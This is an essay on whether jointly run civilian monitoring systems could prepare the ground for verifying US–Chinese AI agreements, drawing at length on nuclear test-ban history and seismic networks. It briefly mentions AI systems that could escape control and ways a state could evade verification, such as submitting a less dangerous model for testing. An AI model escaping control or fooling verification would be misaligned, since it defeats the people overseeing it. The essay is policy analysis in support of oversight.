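# Shared civilian monitoring systems as groundwork for verifying AI agreements

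## The proposal and what would count as evidence for it

A shared civilian monitoring system is a set of instruments, data links and analysis that several states run together for an everyday purpose, but whose data could also help show whether one of them is keeping an agreement. The standard example is a network of seismometers, which locates earthquakes and also records underground nuclear explosions. Some researchers want rival states, above all the United States and China, to start building and testing comparable systems for artificial intelligence (AI) before any treaty depends on them. If the two governments ever decided to limit AI, the instruments, data rules and working relations would already exist.

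These researchers see undetected cheating as the obstacle to an agreement. Suppose the United States and China would both prefer that neither train AI systems above a certain size. If one stops and the other secretly continues, the one that stopped falls behind. Both know this, so neither stops. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each finds it safer to defect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that, for some AI risks, a state that holds back alone does not even make itself safe. A state that avoids building a system that could escape control or help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction is still exposed to the same hazard from a careless rival, and it has weakened its own industry.

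By late 2026 the US and China had agreed on little that anyone could check. In September they announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how this would work. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China.

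### What an agreement could cover

Proposals for AI agreements mostly concern large training runs (the computations that produce a new AI model), stocks of AI chips, how data centres are used, or incident reporting. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a US–Chinese agreement on training runs. Each side would have to declare in advance any run above a set quantity of computation and let monitors follow it. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's large runs but allow development to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the same two states would cap the scale of training and restrict dangerous research.

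Verifying an AI agreement involves several smaller tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the tasks of locating chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and ensuring that tests of a model are authentic, so that nobody submits a less dangerous model than the one in use.

Some AI agreements would be much harder to verify than others. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a common project, because members of a joint institution can normally see what happens to its money and machines. They thought rules on computation inside data centres could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort. For joint detection of AI emergencies, their answer after the same five years was "maybe". They expected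 only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then, because these weapons move around and armies keep them secret.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting measurements of an activity. Verification means judging, from those measurements and other evidence, whether a party is keeping its agreement. (Some writers, Harack and colleagues among them, use "verification" for both.)

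Two governments can agree that something was built and still disagree about whether it broke a treaty. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes one such dispute. A 1972 treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large missile-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow did not deny that the radar existed, but argued that it would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and suggested a definition of the country's "periphery" that included Krasnoyarsk. Washington pressed the matter even though the radar had questionable military value, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. No neutral body ruled on such disputes. Under every US–Soviet arms treaty,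 each government analysed the data for itself and reached its own conclusion.

Punishing a violator is also a separate matter. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities and reports apparent violations but leaves the response to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

### The capacity claim and the trust claim

The strongest argument for the proposal is about lead time. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them, but political openings can come suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that moved even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. So states should choose a system that they would find useful anyway and run it while little is at stake. Engineers would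 have time to find the faults and lawyers to settle who may see which data, so negotiators could adopt a working system when an opening comes.

Ordinary demand might also fund the tools. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets one party run agreed code on another party's data without seeing the data. Companies developed it for commercial reasons. A regulator could use it to check what a model's training data contained, and a customer could use it to confirm which model was answering. The same tools could serve company standards, national law and treaties. Harack does not think the current versions would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them, so the commercial tool would only be a starting point for arms control.

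*From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case outside AI, the transponders that ships carry to avoid collisions. Once most large vessels were broadcasting their identity, governments began using the signals to enforce fishing agreements and trace pollution. Captains who want to evade sanctions or fishing rules switch the transponder off. The transponder history is sound, but three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust Labs, which is developing particles for cooling the planet, so they have an interest in the view that measurement should start early and agreement can follow.

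The proposal combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The capacity claim is that running a civilian system produces the instruments, methods and experts that verification later needs. The trust claim is that rivals who run the system together become more willing to trust its data, or each other.

The most direct support for the capacity claim from nuclear history is in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which found that every one of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems had a weaker predecessor. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. American and Soviet inspectors counted intermediate-range missiles before they counted the long-range ones that mattered more. Baker concludes that states should build an initial, incomplete system for AI and leave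 room to close the gaps. But the predecessors in these examples were themselves arms-control or safeguards systems, so they support starting small, not starting with a civilian purpose. Baker also acknowledges that a monitoring system deters less if everyone can see that it is poor, and that each party then has more reason to cheat before the other does. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection. An incomplete system is fairly safe as long as no state relies on it for its security, which is an argument for building it before the treaty.

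The trust claim needs a further distinction, between trust in the data and trust in the other government. Trust in the data is confidence that the readings are genuine, complete and correctly analysed, and a state can have it while thinking the other government thoroughly dishonest. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors sat outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty held without either side having to take the other's word. The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, conflates the two kinds of trust when it argues that adversaries must first be able to trust each other and that verification technology would make this possible. The technology directly provides trust in the data. Whether trust in the government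 follows depends on what the data show, and at Krasnoyarsk reliable data gave Washington reason to doubt Moscow's compliance with its other treaties as well.

There is some evidence that attitudes can become friendlier. In *Science & Global Security*, Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine credit the US–Soviet talks of 1982 to 1990 on measuring nuclear tests with changing attitudes about Soviet compliance. But those were government negotiations over existing treaties, so we cannot conclude from them that a civilian project would have had the same effect.

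### What a system can miss or misread

Every monitoring system has a detection threshold, the smallest event it can reliably detect. Console's *The GSE Story* summarises an estimate for nuclear tests that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in 1969. Seismometers could easily detect explosions of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). They could detect explosions of one to ten kilotons in most regions. Explosions below one kiloton were difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled the blast.

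Detecting an event establishes only that something happened. Identifying it, for example as an explosion rather than an earthquake, or a nuclear test rather than a quarry blast, takes a clearer signal, so a network's threshold for identification is always higher than its threshold for detection. In AI monitoring, likewise, a power meter may show that a data centre is running at full capacity without showing whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

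A monitoring network can raise false alarms and miss real violations. Suppose it records 1,000 harmless events a year and its analysts misread 1% of them as violations, producing ten false alarms. If a state also cheats once that year and the analysts catch nine in ten real violations, the expected number of true alarms is 0.9, so any particular alarm has about one chance in twelve of being right (0.9 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 8%). Requiring confirmation from a second, independent kind of measurement with the same error rates cuts false alarms to one a decade (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year), but also lowers the share of real violations caught from 90% to 81%. An alarm would then be right roughly nine times in ten. This improvement depends on the two measurements being independent; if the same quarry blast looks like a violation on both instruments, the second adds little.

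Everyday use ought to help because it gives operators practice. People who run an earthquake network constantly deal with harmless events, so they can find out how often they misread one. People who run an instrument used only for a treaty have far fewer events to learn from.

No calculation can determine how much error a government should accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed test ban and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that no technical expert had derived either number. Paul Nitze, who had advised the Reagan administration on arms control, told the US Senate in 1988 that a new missile treaty gave "not perfect confidence, but high confidence" that the United States would get some sign of a militarily meaningful deployment. Others demand more confidence, sometimes for reasons unrelated to verification. Van der Vink and Paine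 accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presenting them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification. A long public record of a network's actual error rates would make such misrepresentation harder, but someone who opposes the treaty itself can always ask for a lower threshold.

### What the history has to show

A nuclear monitoring network supports the capacity claim only if the civilian work came before the agreement and made it easier to reach. The work must also have supplied something the agreement used, such as stations, a data format, a method of analysis or people who knew how to run them. Calling a network "civilian" requires care, because armed forces and intelligence agencies have often paid for earthquake science. The trust claim requires evidence that the joint work changed the minds of officials who had doubted the other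 side's data or conduct, not just that scientists became friends.

The rival explanation is that political will produces both the network and the treaty. When two governments want better relations, they let their scientists share instruments, and they also sign agreements. If the network appears first, an observer can mistake it for the cause of the treaty.

Both sides can cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Harack and colleagues, drawing on Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, hold that new ways of verifying missiles widened the realistic options and eventually made the treaty possible. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts think US–Soviet relations changed first and the treaty was the result. These accounts are compatible, since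 warmer relations may have made the leaders willing to agree, and inspection methods may have let them go further than they would have dared without them. This combined account makes a much weaker claim for technology than the Center for Humane Technology's view that nuclear limits came about "largely because of technology".

The more careful advocates concede most of this. Harack and colleagues write that AI computations will stay largely unverifiable without political will, and Scher and Thiergart assume political will from the start. Daley holds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The remaining dispute is whether early technical work makes any difference once political will exists.

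Political will comes and goes, which helps separate its effect from that of technical capacity. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* (1985) observes that a technical problem once solved stays solved, while détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. The most informative cases are therefore those in which joint work began or continued while relations were bad and negotiators later adopted it. If only political will mattered, they could have built an equivalent just as fast from scratch. Expertise may last less well than equipment. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (2026), warns that future negotiators may lack the necessary skills if talks stall for long. The network that monitors nuclear tests has flourished since the 1990s with no treaty in force, which proves that capacity does not create commitment but leaves open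 whether it helps governments that are already willing.

Nobody can rerun a negotiation without the civilian monitoring work, so only indirect evidence can show whether agreement would have been harder. The relevant questions are whether governments could have got the same data from their own satellites and seismic arrays, how long a substitute would have taken to build, and whether negotiators narrowed or abandoned a ban where no adequate system existed.

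## 1957 to 1963: a network designed before the treaty it was meant to serve

In the summer of 1958 scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies spent seven weeks in Geneva designing a worldwide network to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. There was no ban yet, and nobody ever built the network. Five years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where monitoring was hardest. This history shows what negotiators lacked without a shared civilian system, but not what such a system achieves, because the Geneva network was a treaty instrument from the start.

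Public fear of fallout created the demand for a ban on nuclear tests. In 1954 debris from BRAVO, a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of its crew. Fallout also delayed tests, sometimes by up to three weeks while testers waited for a safe wind, so they tried testing underground. On 19 September 1957 they set off RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada and the first whose radioactive products stayed entirely below the surface. RAINIER was still the only test of this kind when the Conference of Experts opened on 1 July 1958, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early attempts to monitor a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT).

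The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the test programme, first announced that seismometers had picked up RAINIER no more than 250 miles (400 km) away. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. The new figure was also doubtful, because the Alaskan instrument had recorded many other signals of similar size that day, and about ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves as strong as RAINIER's. To be sure that a signal came from Nevada, analysts would have had to match it with signals from the same event at other stations.

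### The first-motion test

The experts relied on P-waves, the fastest waves that an earthquake or explosion sends through the Earth. These waves travel through rock much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when a P-wave arrives, analysts can work out where it started.

The experts tried to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes rock in some directions and pulls it in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. One clear downward first movement therefore ruled out an explosion. Upward first movements were much weaker evidence of an explosion, because all the stations with a clear signal might lie where an earthquake had pushed. The Western delegates wanted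 clear signals from at least five stations for each event.

They also refused to depend on stations staffed by the host country, because a government that planned to cheat would have controlled the evidence. At most stations, switching a few wires could make an upward movement appear on the record as a downward one, disguising an explosion as an earthquake.

### Three designs

Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. He had spaced them to pick up the sound of explosions in the air and expected existing earthquake observatories to cover underground tests. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, then calculated that the five-station rule would require about 650 stations if the network had to identify nearly everything down to one kiloton. Fedorov indicated that his government would not accept that many. William Penney, the head of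 the British delegation, proposed a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, each post with about ten seismometers.

| Design | Posts on land | Underground events it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Existing observatories (Western estimate) | none added | 5% of those at 1 kiloton and above, 50% at 5 and above, 90% at 20 and above |
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | no agreed figure; Western experts thought it inadequate at 1 kiloton |
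| American estimate | about 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton and above |
| Penney's compromise | 160–170 | 90% at 5 kilotons and above, a small share at 1 kiloton |

The conference recommended a system based on Penney's. The experts estimated that between 20 (the Soviet figure) and 100 (the American one) events a year as strong as a five-kiloton explosion would remain unidentified, so somebody would have to visit the sites. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, describes such an inspection. A team would search for fresh tunnels, mine shafts and signs of heavy transport, and if suspicion remained, it might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The experts did not settle who would order a visit. The West wanted one for every suspicious unidentified event, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

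Scoville's account contains some of the best early evidence for the trust claim. Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban so that it could test in secret while the West stopped. By the end, every Western representative Scoville spoke to about this had changed his mind. The Soviet side had accepted 15 to 20 posts on its own territory, each with a staff of 30 or more, as well as inspections in principle and occasional sampling flights with foreign observers on board. It had also pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, which would have made little sense if it planned to cheat. Scoville predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught violating it. Moscow did openly abandon the moratorium in 1961, although it had clearly been preparing the new tests for some time.

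But the delegates' changes of mind had little effect on people who opposed a ban for other reasons. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, complained that the conference had ignored deliberate evasion.

### New data and a muffled bomb

President Eisenhower responded to the experts' report within a day by offering to suspend tests for a year, and treaty negotiations began in Geneva on 31 October 1958. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the experts had been too optimistic. The United States had fired eight more underground shots in October, in a series called HARDTACK II, and two of them had produced useful seismic data. American seismologists concluded that RAINIER's signal had been weaker than they had thought, so many more earthquakes resembled an explosion of a given size. They also found first motion harder to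 read through background noise. They believed Penney's network would identify 90% of events only at yields of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five.

Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the correct figure for those two countries was about zero.

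Part of his error came from how he converted seismic signals into explosive yields. Seismologists measure signals by magnitude, a scale on which each whole step means ground motion ten times larger. Romney apparently used the formula m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. It gives about 19 kilotons for magnitude 4.75. Later measurements in Nevada gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which puts the same magnitude at about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the relation is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so a bomb of only 2.5 kilotons produces that magnitude. Soviet tests were therefore much easier to detect than Washington believed. Romney also estimated that 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year, when the true number is nearer 7,500.

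Soviet scientists correctly challenged the American earthquake counts at the time. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but their work was so highly classified that the error went uncorrected for several years. The estimates for the Soviet Union came from earthquake records of 1932 and 1936. An open network that only catalogued earthquakes would have exposed the mistake.

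The revision also undid some of the goodwill from the summer. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that it "will appear to the Soviets as a breach of faith". The Soviet delegation at first refused to discuss the new data, saying that the seismometers were not the model the experts had specified. The experts had made their conclusions from a single explosion look firm, so an ordinary scientific correction looked like a diplomatic retreat. Advocates of early joint work rarely mention this hazard.

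The second setback was a theoretical result from Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He calculated that a tester could reduce a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding it in a very large underground cavity. An underground blast normally crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the cavity is large enough, the pressure on its walls stays low and the rock springs back. This technique is called decoupling because the explosion passes less of its energy to the rock.

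A government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely, which would make a ten-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion. Small chemical explosions in 1960 supported the theory but gave a factor below 300. Nobody knew whether a state could dig such a hole, let alone in secret. The United States planned a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons and expected the cavity to take nearly a year and cost $3.2 million. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a study based partly on interviews with the participants, reports that the United States still had not fired a decoupled nuclear shot by September 1965.

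The objection remained despite the practical difficulty. A Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group concluded in September 1959 that the question might stay unresolved even after several years of work. The group also estimated that, of the 675 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union with the strength of a one-to-two-kiloton explosion, a network with improved instruments would detect 670 and identify 30 as earthquakes. With more sensitive instruments, inspectors would thus have had a longer list of suspicious events, unless analysts also found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions.

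The Soviet delegates eventually admitted that the theory was sound but resented it. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade one. Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory in Geneva although he favoured a ban, later reflected that it implied the Russians were capable of cheating on a massive scale. Verification experts have to work out how a country could cheat, and their counterparts can easily take this as an accusation.

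### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, with about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and a joint research programme, but it wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and would not say how many inspections it would allow. The leaders were due to meet in Paris that May, but the chance of an agreement there was lost after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

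The Soviet Union later offered three inspections, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three in December 1962, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. By then the United States was asking for eight to ten, and in February 1963 it lowered this to seven. Defence secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six, and Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner thought five would be enough.

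Simple arithmetic supports Daley's point that both numbers were political judgments. In August 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would give a 9–14% chance of reaching the site of any one concealed test, and three visits a 4–6% chance. Intelligence about which events were most suspicious would have improved the odds under either quota. The best American argument for seven was tactical, and came from William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency. He pointed out that a country would have to keep one or two inspections in reserve until the end of the year, so a quota of three might allow only one before then.

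Misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections might be enough. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. Soviet delegates also said that Wiesner had privately recommended an offer of two or three, and the Americans never denied that account. Khrushchev later said he had felt betrayed when Washington rejected his offer, which he had made despite opposition at home and from China.

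The two sides were also deadlocked over whether to settle first how inspections would work, as Washington wanted, or how many there would be, as Moscow wanted. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this an impasse in a joint letter of April 1963, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The Western side had worked out detailed inspection procedures, but Soviet delegates would not discuss them. Under these procedures, an inspection area could cover up to 500 square kilometres, the team would have six weeks, and the Soviet Union could fly the inspectors in its own aircraft along routes of its choosing.

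The flight rules were meant to address the Soviet fear of espionage. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments that wanted to plant spies. In his memoirs he gave a more specific reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy assured him that the United States would not use inspections to gather other information. But Burr and Montford show that under Eisenhower, American officials had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. The Soviet Union therefore had grounds for suspicion even if every inspector behaved properly.

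### The treaty without underground tests

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also demand a moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, for a last attempt at a comprehensive ban, but their hosts said the Soviet seismologists were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. The attempt lasted a few days. The three governments initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August.

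The treaty set up no monitoring system and no inspections. Each party relied on its own remote monitoring, which negotiators call national technical means and which needs no help from the other side. Air sampling and other long-range methods worked well enough for explosions in the open. The West thought it had to send people onto Soviet soil only to check for underground tests, which the treaty did not cover.

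### Was the monitoring good enough after all?

Richards and Zavales argue that the technical pessimism of 1963 was mistaken. They hold that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the capability Washington wanted, and that the unbuilt Geneva network would have far exceeded it.

The first-motion test proved unreliable because background noise often hides the start of a P-wave. A later test compares P-waves with surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth. An earthquake typically produces surface waves several times stronger than those of an explosion with equally strong P-waves. Seismologists published clear evidence of this in 1963, too late for the negotiations. A 1983 analysis by Sykes and colleagues, on which Richards and Zavales rely, found that depth or a position far out at sea was enough to identify 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes. The surface-wave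 comparison classified the remaining 10%.

This would have been good enough for the treaty that Washington proposed in 1960, which covered events from magnitude 4.75. By 1962, however, the United States was asking for a ban on underground tests of any size, which no network could have fully policed. Richards and Zavales acknowledge that the stations of the late 1960s would have needed reinforcement in Eurasia. A country that wanted to cheat could also have tested in loose, dry ground, where an explosion produces about a seventh of the signal it would in the volcanic rock of the Nevada tests. Their finding is persuasive for unconcealed tests of more than a few kilotons, but weaker for small or muffled ones.

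The claim about the Geneva network is more speculative. Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have worked down to magnitude 3, when the stated aim was magnitude 4, which means picking up signals ten times smaller. They infer this from modern networks, including one whose 50 main stations reach about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. But those stations send their data continuously to a central computer, and most stations of 1958 recorded on paper. A Geneva network would probably have reached magnitude 3 only after years of new equipment. (Console repeated the estimate in 2025, but took it from Richards and Zavales.)

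### Whether a working network would have changed the outcome

Better data did change the American government's position. From 1960 the Pentagon paid for a large programme of seismological research, including new earthquake stations around the world. By mid-1962 its scientists had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. In August the United States offered to let host states staff most of the monitoring stations, under international observers, and to accept fewer inspections. In early 1963 the two sides exchanged lists of 76 American and 73 Soviet stations that could form a network, and their proposals for the number of sealed automatic recorders inside the Soviet Union differed by only four (three against seven). With an adequate earthquake catalogue in 1959, they could have reached this point before the U-2 affair, while a moratorium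 was in force and Eisenhower wanted a treaty.

Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, argued for using civilian stations in August 1962. She counted about 800 seismological stations in operation and pointed out that 65 countries had reported a recent French underground test to an American data centre within six weeks. She thought that using such stations would cost less than building new ones, and that scientists would stay committed to a network that served their own research. She doubted that many would want to spend their careers policing a test ban. Her proposal is an early version of the idea researchers now put forward for AI.

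A network would not have removed the other obstacles. It could not have disproved decoupling, and some events would still have required on-site inspections, which Khrushchev feared for reasons unrelated to seismology. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States needed tests "in all environments" to stay ahead, so even perfect monitoring would not have changed their position. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who supported a ban, told other delegations that the Senate would reject a treaty with only three inspections. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban with a number of inspections Moscow would accept.

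The negotiators probably missed their best chance because of the technical gap in 1959 and 1960, when both governments were closest to a ban on larger underground tests. By 1963 the main obstacles to a comprehensive ban were political, and a working network would have narrowed the dispute but not settled it.

The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the limited treaty on four conditions, among them a vigorous programme of underground tests and better American monitoring of other countries' tests. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which gave seismologists the data the Geneva experts had lacked.

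## 1960 to 1976: a worldwide earthquake network paid for by the US military

While the test-ban talks were failing, the US Defense Department paid for a worldwide network of earthquake stations that needed no treaty. Observatories and universities in about 60 countries hosted the stations, but the Soviet Union stayed out. Scientists in many countries studied copies of the records. The network helped seismologists confirm plate tectonics and gave them their first dependable way to tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake.

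The idea for the network came from the Berkner panel, the American experts who had also reviewed the theory of decoupling. In March 1959 the panel recommended putting modern instruments into 100 to 200 of the world's existing stations and spending about $18 million a year on seismology. Until then American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Richards and Zavales report that the government provided money on the new scale.

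Seismologists needed the network. At the end of the Second World War, most observatories still lacked properly calibrated instruments, according to *Global Earthquake Monitoring* (1977), a report by a National Research Council panel. Even in October 1958, fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two most useful HARDTACK II explosions were calibrated well enough to measure a magnitude. The American and Soviet delegations then spent much of 1959 arguing over those magnitudes.

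The Defense Department started its Vela research programme on 2 September 1959 and gave it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). One part, Vela Uniform, dealt with underground explosions. *Research Support History* (National Research Council, 1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, 2022) gives $450 million for Vela Uniform by 1970, a total that probably includes more than seismology.

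On either figure, the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) was a small part of the programme. By 1967 Vela Uniform had spent about $9 million on it. American institutions had added more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps more than $6.5 million, about a third of the total.

### Identical instruments

The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency in the US Commerce Department, installed the first station in 1961 and eventually set up 123. Most went to institutions that already studied earthquakes or seemed likely to start. The sites included an Italian castle, an Icelandic police station and an abandoned gold mine in Australia, according to the US Geological Survey's *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971).

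Each station had six seismometers. Three recorded fast vibrations, with periods of about one second, and three recorded slow ones, with periods of tens of seconds. In each set, one measured vertical movement and two measured horizontal movement. The designers split the instruments this way to keep the ground's constant trembling, at periods of three to nine seconds, off the records.

The instruments had to match so that analysts would not misjudge the size of an event. Suppose the ground at two stations moves by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A seismograph that magnifies 50,000 times draws a wiggle 5 mm high, and one that magnifies 100,000 times draws a wiggle 10 mm high. An analyst who knows both settings can calculate the same ground movement from either record. One who assumes that both instruments magnify 50,000 times will think the ground at the second station moved twice as far,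 which adds 0.3 to the magnitude. By the later formula for Nevada, this mistake would make a 5-kiloton explosion look like one of about 12 kilotons.

Every seismograph magnifies some periods more than others, so a single magnification figure is not enough to interpret its records. Two observatories with different instruments could record the same wave with different shapes and with peaks at different times. At a WWSSN station, the operator could adjust the magnification of the fast instruments from 3,125 to 400,000, in factors of two, with almost no effect on the shape of the trace. A test pulse at the beginning and end of every record let a seismologist on another continent check how the instrument had been responding. The same ground movement now gave the same trace at every WWSSN station, apart from a known scale factor.

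Arrival times had to be measured just as carefully. At distances of several hundred kilometres, P-waves travel at roughly 8 km a second, so a clock that is wrong by one second puts a station's distance estimate off by about 8 km. That is a large error, because in 1960 the Soviet Union proposed allowing an inspection only if the stations had narrowed an event down to 200 square kilometres, a circle about 16 km across. The WWSSN's crystal clocks drifted by less than a hundredth of a second a day, and the equipment printed a broadcast time signal on the record every 12 hours.

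Before the network existed, an observatory's paper records rarely left the building. The Coast and Geodetic Survey set up a centre in Washington to microfilm the WWSSN's records and distribute copies. Researchers could then quickly obtain a full set of records for any earthquake, and the National Research Council counted the time this saved among the network's greatest contributions.

### Plate tectonics

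During the 1960s, both the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of those locations rose by a factor of three to five. On a map, the more precise locations formed narrow, almost continuous belts around large areas with few earthquakes. In the new theory of plate tectonics, these areas are rigid plates and the belts are their edges.

The network also helped seismologists work out how a fault was oriented and how it slipped, which they infer from the direction the ground first moves at stations around the world. This first motion had failed as a way to identify explosions, but it worked well for earthquakes with clear signals at many stations. The share of inconsistent readings in these studies fell from about 20% to less than 1% once they used WWSSN records.

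The clearest test of plate tectonics concerned fractures on the ocean floor. Mid-ocean ridges are broken into segments that are offset sideways from one another, with fractures between them. The WWSSN data showed that the rock on either side of these fractures slips in the opposite direction to the offset. Plate tectonics predicts this because the ridge was offset from the start and new sea floor spreads outward from each segment. In the conventional view, the fracture had dragged the segments apart, so the rock should still have been slipping in the direction of the offset.

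The council's panel consisted of earthquake seismologists who were asking for money to keep the network going, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight. But the fracture result was a prediction that could have failed, and checking it with uncalibrated instruments would have been very hard. Seismologists from 17 countries who answered the panel's request for comments also generally endorsed the network.

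### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The network recorded Soviet tests almost immediately. On 11 October 1961, six of the new stations and one in Sweden detected the Soviet Union's first underground nuclear explosion, which took place in Kazakhstan and had a magnitude of about 4.8. Few people outside government seem to have known about it. When the US Atomic Energy Commission announced a Soviet underground test in February 1962, the press widely reported it as the first, and most published lists left out the October explosion until the 1980s.

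Seismologists could misinterpret data even from good instruments. In December 1961 the United States fired GNOME, a three-kiloton explosion about 350 metres down in New Mexico salt. Because seismologists did not yet know how much the speed of seismic waves varies between regions, they calculated from the arrival times that the explosion was about 130 km underground. Nobody can drill that deep, so GNOME would have counted as an earthquake under the criteria the Soviet Union had proposed. Analysts could correct for such variations once they had records of events whose true positions they knew.

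The better method of identification was to compare an event's P-waves with its surface waves. Seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude (mb) from P-waves with periods of around a second, and the surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from surface waves with periods of about 20 seconds. An explosion is small and sudden, so it produces relatively little of the slow surface wave. An earthquake usually involves a longer fault that takes more time to slip, so it produces much more.

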